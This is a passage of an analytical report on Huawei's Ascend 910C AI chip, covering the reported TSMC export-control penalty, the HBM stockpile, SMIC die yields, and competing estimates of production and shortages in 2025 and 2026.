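There is no sign that TSMC paid a $1 billion fine over its work for Sophgo. In April 2025 Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more to settle the investigation into that work. Eight days later, Patel and colleagues wrote that TSMC "is being fined $1 billion", though Reuters had described the penalty only as possible.

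The size of the possible fine follows from US law. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* explains that a penalty can reach twice the value of the unauthorised transactions. With SemiAnalysis's estimate of the wafers, the maximum would be:

2 × $500 million = $1 billion

The match does not confirm either figure, because SemiAnalysis published its estimate after the Reuters report and could have worked backwards from it. Tom's Hardware also noted that there had been no official action. In similar cases, the Commerce Department first sends the company a proposed charging letter listing the alleged violations and calculating the fine, and gives it 30 days to respond.

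BIS had not fined TSMC $1 billion by February 2026. That month Applied Materials, an American maker of chip equipment, agreed to pay $252 million over shipments to SMIC. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) calls this the second-highest penalty in BIS's history. BIS had fined Seagate $300 million in 2023 for selling hard drives to Huawei, so a $1 billion fine for TSMC would have made Applied Materials' penalty the third-highest. In August 2026 the House committee still described TSMC's penalty as "potential".

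### The memory stockpile

Huawei had more warning of the controls on memory. According to CSIS, the US plan to restrict HBM sales to China leaked to Bloomberg in August 2024. BIS announced the controls on 2 December, and Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) gives 31 December as the deadline for complying with most of them. Chinese buyers therefore had about four months after the leak to stock up.

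SemiAnalysis estimated that China obtained 13 million HBM stacks, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. By its estimate, Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million (61 percent of its direct supply) in the month between the US announcement of the ban and the deadline. SemiAnalysis did not publish a full calculation, and it also described Samsung's rush as lasting a quarter, so the 7 million may cover more than December.

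It is also unclear how much of this memory Huawei received. In April 2025 SemiAnalysis attributed all 13 million stacks to Huawei, but in September it gave the same number for China as a whole. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei had enough HBM for at least a year of its planned production, mostly from Samsung and possibly bought through shell companies.

SemiAnalysis wrote in September that the controls covered memory "more advanced than HBM2E", which would exempt the type in the 910C. That seems to be a mistake, since Covington states that the controls cover every HBM stack then in production, and Bloomberg reported that they start at HBM2.

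CSIS describes Huawei's purchases before the December controls as legal, but that depends on who the seller thought the buyer was. Restrictions on Huawei had covered many foreign-made goods since 2020. In a recent case under those restrictions, BIS (2026) announced that the German manufacturer Bosch would pay $36 million over foreign-made components it had shipped to Huawei or its affiliates between September 2020 and September 2024. The same parts could thus be legal to sell to one Chinese company and illegal to sell to another:

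| Transaction | Status under US rules |
|---|---|
| TSMC dies diverted to Huawei through Sophgo | Prohibited without a licence |
| HBM sold to an unrestricted Chinese firm before 31 December 2024, with no known link to Huawei | Generally legal |
| HBM sold to a firm known to be buying for Huawei, from September 2020 | Prohibited without a licence |
| Separate HBM stacks sold to China from 31 December 2024 | Prohibited without a licence |
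| HBM attached to a chip below the performance limits | Allowed on paper |

SemiAnalysis believes that traders exploited the exception in the last row in 2025. CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's only HBM distributor in Greater China, supplied HBM2E to Faraday, a chip-design services company. Faraday had a packaging firm attach the memory to a cheap 16 nm logic die and shipped the result to China, where buyers could melt the solder and recover the memory. SemiAnalysis suspected that the packages used weak, low-temperature solder to make this easier.

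The main public evidence for this scheme is that CoAsia's revenue jumped soon after the controls began. The jump fits the account but does not show that the memory ended up in 910Cs. By September 2025 CoAsia's revenue had returned to normal, and SemiAnalysis believed the shipments had stopped, though it did not rule out smuggling by other routes. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 assumes that some of the memory for that year's 910Cs was smuggled in during 2025.

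## How many could be made: yield and production estimates

Every 910C needs two working compute dies, eight memory stacks and a successful assembly, and the scarcest of these limits how many Huawei can make. Huawei has not published a production total. Outside figures for the 910C in 2025 range from 100,000 to about 650,000 units, partly because they count different things.

### From wafer to finished chip

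The 910B die, which the 910C also uses, measures 665.61 square millimetres, according to CSIS. That is larger than the original 910's compute die, so CSET's suggestion that Huawei might have shrunk it was wrong. SMIC makes the dies on wafers 300 millimetres across. For a wafer of diameter *d* and a die of area *S*, a standard approximation gives the number of whole dies:

πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ √(2S) ≈ 106 − 26 = 80

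The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's. The second removes the dies that the round edge cuts off.

A source told CSIS that about 20 percent of the 80 dies worked fully, which is 16 dies, or enough for eight packages. Industry sources added that roughly 75 percent of packages survived assembly. One wafer therefore produced about six finished chips:

80 × 0.20 ÷ 2 × 0.75 = 6

At a die yield of 40 percent, the same wafer would produce 12.

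The calculation assumes that Huawei tests its dies before joining them. If it paired untested dies at a 20 percent yield, both dies would work in only 4 percent of pairs. Even with testing, each assembly failure can waste two good dies and eight stacks of memory.

In early 2025 SMIC was processing about 20,000 7 nm wafers a month. It had just acquired unused equipment from other Chinese factories and was aiming for 50,000 by the end of the year. At six 910Cs per wafer, 50,000 wafers would be enough for 300,000 chips a month, but CSIS thought SMIC was unlikely to use all its capacity for the 910C, since Huawei also needed 7 nm chips for phones, laptops and telecoms equipment.

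Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS report, has since testified to Congress at least twice. He repeated the 50,000-wafer target in his House testimony, *DeepSeek*. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his December 2025 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, he said SMIC had been stuck at 7 nm for years. He did not update the 20 percent yield figure in either testimony.

### Why large dies have low yields

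Defects land more or less at random across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. If any defect ruins a die, the yield is:

yield = e^(−area × defect density)

A 20 percent yield on a die of 6.66 square centimetres implies about 0.24 defects per square centimetre. The table shows what several yields would mean for a wafer of 910C dies, and what the yield of a 400-square-millimetre die would be at the same defect density.

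| 910C die yield | Defects per cm² | Finished 910Cs per wafer | Yield of a 400 mm² die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.24 | 6 | 38% |
| 30% | 0.18 | 9 | 49% |
| 40% | 0.14 | 12 | 58% |
| 60% | 0.08 | 18 | 74% |

The formula somewhat underestimates yield, because defects tend to cluster and a chipmaker can switch off a faulty core and sell the rest of the die.

The Ascend 950 relies on SMIC much more than the 910C did. It has two smaller dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and Epoch AI says the likely reason is that smaller dies have higher yields. A wafer holds about 143 of them. At 0.24 defects per square centimetre, 54 would work, enough for 27 packages, compared with eight for the larger dies.

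*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the US think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, suggests that manufacturing limits could explain why Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, is less powerful than the 910C. That is plausible, but the smaller chip may still have been the better choice. Before packaging losses, 27 Ascend 950s provide about 27,000 TFLOPS at 8-bit precision, compared with 12,000 from eight 910Cs. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* similarly argues that smaller dies with advanced packaging could give Chinese companies reasonable yields and large volumes. The gain is uncertain because SMIC makes the 950 on its newer N+3 process, which may have more defects.

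### The reports of 20, 30 and 40 percent

The 40 percent figure comes from a February 2025 Financial Times report, which CSIS says relied on two anonymous people. According to TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025), the report put the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips at nearly 40 percent, up from 20 percent a year earlier. The report also said that the improvement had made the Ascend line profitable for the first time and that Huawei was aiming for a 60 percent yield.

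Industry sources told CSIS that this was wrong and that the yield was still 20 percent. CSIS suggests that the newspaper's sources may have counted dies that worked with reduced performance. If so, both figures could be right, with 16 fully working dies and another 16 partly working ones on each wafer. CSIS found little demand for degraded chips, but Huawei may be able to sell dies with only minor faults. For example, the 48-core version of the 910C could be a 50-core design with one core switched off in each die.

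The yields of SMIC's phone chips provide a rough check on the Ascend estimates. CSIS put phone chip yields at 50 to 70 percent, and Epoch AI gives the size of one such chip, the Kirin 9020, as 137 square millimetres. At the defect density implied by a 20 percent Ascend yield, a chip of that size would yield 72 percent, close to the top of CSIS's range. A 40 percent Ascend yield would imply 83 percent. The phone figures therefore fit the lower estimate better, although they also come from CSIS's sources and may describe a different phone chip.

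The 30 percent figure is a May 2025 estimate by Vijay Rakesh, an analyst at Mizuho Securities, which TechNode reported secondhand from another news site. Rakesh applied it to the 910C as a whole but blamed SMIC's 7 nm process, which suggests it is a die yield. It could also be the combined yield of die production and packaging, since a 40 percent die yield multiplied by a 75 percent packaging yield is 30 percent, though that match may be a coincidence.

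A yield of 20 percent is low, but large chips are hard for any manufacturer to make without defects. CSIS notes that when Nvidia moved to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020, about 41.5 percent of its dies were free of defects. Apple's much smaller A12 phone chip had a yield above 90 percent with roughly the same number of defects per unit of area.

### The stock of TSMC dies and the memory limit

SMIC's yield does not affect 910Cs built from the dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC. The 2 million or more dies that officials described to CSIS would make 1 million packages, of which about 750,000 would survive assembly, if the officials counted only working dies. SemiAnalysis's higher estimate of 2.9 million dies would allow about 1.1 million working 910Cs if none went into 910Bs, but many did. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs.

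Memory supply also limits production. China's estimated 13 million HBM stacks would have been enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs if every stack had gone into a working 910C. Huawei could not make that many because other companies took some of the stacks, each 910B also uses four, and failed packages waste more.

Epoch AI tried to work out how much was left at the start of 2026. It assumed that Huawei received 80 percent of the stacks, and that 80 percent of packages survived assembly. It then subtracted the memory for about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs made in late 2024 and 2025:

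Received: 13 million × 0.8 = 10.4 million stacks

Used: (300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million stacks

Left for 2026: 2.8 million ÷ 8 × 0.8 = 280,000 910Cs

The result depends heavily on Huawei's share of the memory. If Huawei had received all 13 million stacks, the remainder would have been enough for 540,000 chips.

### Estimates for 2025

The main figures for 2025 mix plans, forecasts and estimates of capacity:

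| Published | Source | Figure for 2025 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Financial Times, via TrendForce | 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs | Huawei's reported plan |
| May 2025 | Mizuho, via TechNode | 700,000 Ascend 910-series chips | Analyst's shipment forecast |
| June 2025 | US Commerce Department | At most 200,000 Ascends | Official assessment of capacity |
| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 805,000 Ascends, including 653,000 910Cs | Model of die and memory supplies |
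| September 2025 | Bloomberg | About 300,000 910Cs; up to 1 million dies for all Ascends | People familiar with Huawei's plans |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 800,000 Ascends | Retrospective estimate |

Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department's under secretary for industry and security, gave the official estimate of Huawei's advanced AI chip capacity at a congressional hearing on 12 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). He said capacity would be "at or below 200,000", according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*, though headlines gave the figure as simply 200,000. He also warned against taking comfort from the number, because China was catching up quickly.

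Kessler may have meant only what Huawei could make with new dies from SMIC, not the TSMC stock. At six chips per wafer, making 200,000 910Cs a year would take about 2,800 wafers a month, or 14 percent of SMIC's 7 nm output in early 2025. That share is plausible for a factory that also makes phone chips, but the 200,000 figure would then understate the total Huawei could ship.

Patel and colleagues reject the figure. They estimate that SMIC would have at least 45,000 wafers a month of advanced capacity by the end of 2025, and argue that a single-digit share of it could produce more than a million dies a year. At CSIS's pessimistic 20 percent yield, a million dies would take about 5,200 wafers a month, or 12 percent of that capacity, so their argument roughly holds. Their claim that 20,000 wafers could produce "millions of Ascend die per month" would work as an annual figure but cannot be right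 as a monthly one, because that many wafers hold only 1.6 million dies before any defects.

Bloomberg's numbers are closer to the higher estimates than they appear. The full article, which Gulf News republished as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, reported that Huawei had 200,000 910Cs to sell to customers and another 100,000 reserved for its cloud unit and possibly state-linked projects. Those 300,000 chips use 600,000 dies. If the other 400,000 dies in Bloomberg's total all went into 910Bs, which use one die each, Huawei would have made 700,000 Ascends, the number Mizuho forecast.

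The larger disagreement is about how many were 910Cs. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis count more than twice as many as Bloomberg. Their total requires about 1.46 million dies, while Bloomberg's sources gave a maximum of 1 million. Epoch AI supports the higher figure, but it uses SemiAnalysis's memory estimates, so its estimate is not independent of theirs.

Some later reports confuse shipments of the 910C with those of the whole Ascend line. The Chinese technology writer 佳明 (2026), in *有钱也买不到？* ("Can't Buy It Even with Money?"), puts 2025 shipments of the 910C alone at 812,000. Other estimates for the whole Ascend line are very close to this figure, so it is probably the Ascend total, mislabeled.

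Huawei said in September 2026 that customers had deployed more than 1,000 910C supernodes, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each was a full CloudMatrix 384, they would contain at least 384,000 chips. This figure excludes 910Cs in ordinary servers, but it would overstate the total if some supernodes were smaller.

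This is a weak test of the 2025 estimates, because the systems include chips made in 2026. If Huawei had made only 100,000 910Cs in 2025, it would have needed at least 284,000 more by September 2026 to fill 1,000 full-size systems. That is possible, but the higher estimates fit the number of systems more easily.

### Forecasts for 2026

According to the September 2025 report in Bloomberg Law's *Huawei to Double Output of AI Chip as Nvidia Wavers in China* (2025), Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. Gulf News' version adds that it wanted up to 1.6 million dies in total and 100,000 units of a new chip with four dies. The numbers add up exactly:

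(600,000 × 2) + (100,000 × 4) = 1,600,000

These were targets, based partly on dies already in stock and on Huawei's own forecasts of yield.

That same month, Patel and colleagues predicted that a memory shortage would reduce production. They expected foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025, while CXMT, China's main memory maker, would produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They thought Huawei could have made more than 5 million without the shortage.

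A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) quotes a Bloomberg report that White House officials had a much higher estimate, expecting capacity for "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. The committee doubted that China could make the chip at scale without foreign parts, "or even at all". The White House figure is hard to believe because even 2 million 910Cs would take 16 million memory stacks, more than China's entire stockpile before Huawei had used any of it.

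Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. It matches the number that the Wall Street Journal reported Huawei expected to ship. Fewer than a third are 910Cs:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Probably not HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled HBM2E |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
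| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The 430,000 is the 280,000 910Cs from the stockpile calculation plus 150,000 made possible by smuggled memory. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei used the smuggled memory in 2025, which saved an equal amount of its stockpile for 2026. It infers the amount of smuggled memory from suppliers' revenue and calls the estimate highly speculative.

If these estimates are roughly right, Patel and colleagues were wrong about the total mainly because Huawei managed to make a chip without HBM. They had considered slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models and large-scale use. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, which needs less memory bandwidth than decode. The chip has as much memory as the 910C, 128 GB, but half the bandwidth. Huawei describes the memory as in-house HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory used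 in phones, partly because what appears to be a photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the compute dies for HBM.

SemiAnalysis also seems to have expected the stockpile to run out too soon. Its shipment estimates for 2024 and 2025 account for about 8 million of the 13 million stacks, before counting packaging losses and purchases by other Chinese companies. Its forecast for Chinese HBM has held up better. Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to supply 240,000 950DTs, close to the 250,000 910Cs at the bottom of SemiAnalysis's range, though the two chips use different amounts of memory and Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT.

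The leftover memory also helps explain why Huawei kept making the 910C after the 950 arrived. The stockpiled 16 GB stacks suit the 910C but not the 950DT, whose smaller version needs four faster stacks of 24 GB each.

The 600,000 target Bloomberg reported now looks too high for the 910C, and Bloomberg did not foresee how many 950PRs Huawei would make. The larger number of chips does not bring an equal gain in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 production will provide less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank cited by David Feith in Senate testimony in June 2026, puts it at 1 to 2 percent of US production.

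### The shortage of 2026

The 910C sold out in August 2026 after ByteDance and Alibaba took the remaining stock, 佳明 reported, while Tencent, Baidu and iFlytek waited for an allocation. Some buyers offered to pay in advance, and resellers at one point charged more than 30 percent above the normal price.

The same article says Huawei delivered 150,000 910Cs in the first quarter. At that rate it would deliver 600,000 in a year, in line with Bloomberg's target. For the year's total to match Epoch AI's 430,000, deliveries would have to fall to about 93,000 a quarter, which would fit a shrinking stock of memory. The first-quarter figure may be unreliable, because the article also puts monthly capacity at only several thousand chips, far below the 50,000 a month that such deliveries require.

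佳明 says SMIC's yield limits output, but considers memory a bigger problem and attributes the shortage to HBM and advanced packaging. Epoch AI also considers HBM the main constraint. Yield probably mattered more in 2026 than before, because Huawei was also running out of TSMC dies and depended more on SMIC.

The shortage has also affected the newer chips. In September, Shilov reported that Huawei had put its overseas plans on hold (*Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, 2026). In October, the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网 reported that Huawei's Eric Xu had urged suppliers to work faster and produce more (*华为AI芯片，不够卖了*, 2026). The article cites a Reuters report that price quotes for the 950DT had risen by 20 to 50 percent in two months, mainly because HBM cost more.

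The 950PR's price also rose, from about 60,000 yuan early in the year to more than 80,000. If Epoch AI is right that the chip contains no HBM, HBM costs cannot directly explain the increase. A shortage of compute dies may have contributed. Yu Chengdong, a senior Huawei executive, acknowledged in the same 虎嗅网 article that China lacked enough advanced chipmaking capacity to meet demand for both phone and AI chips.
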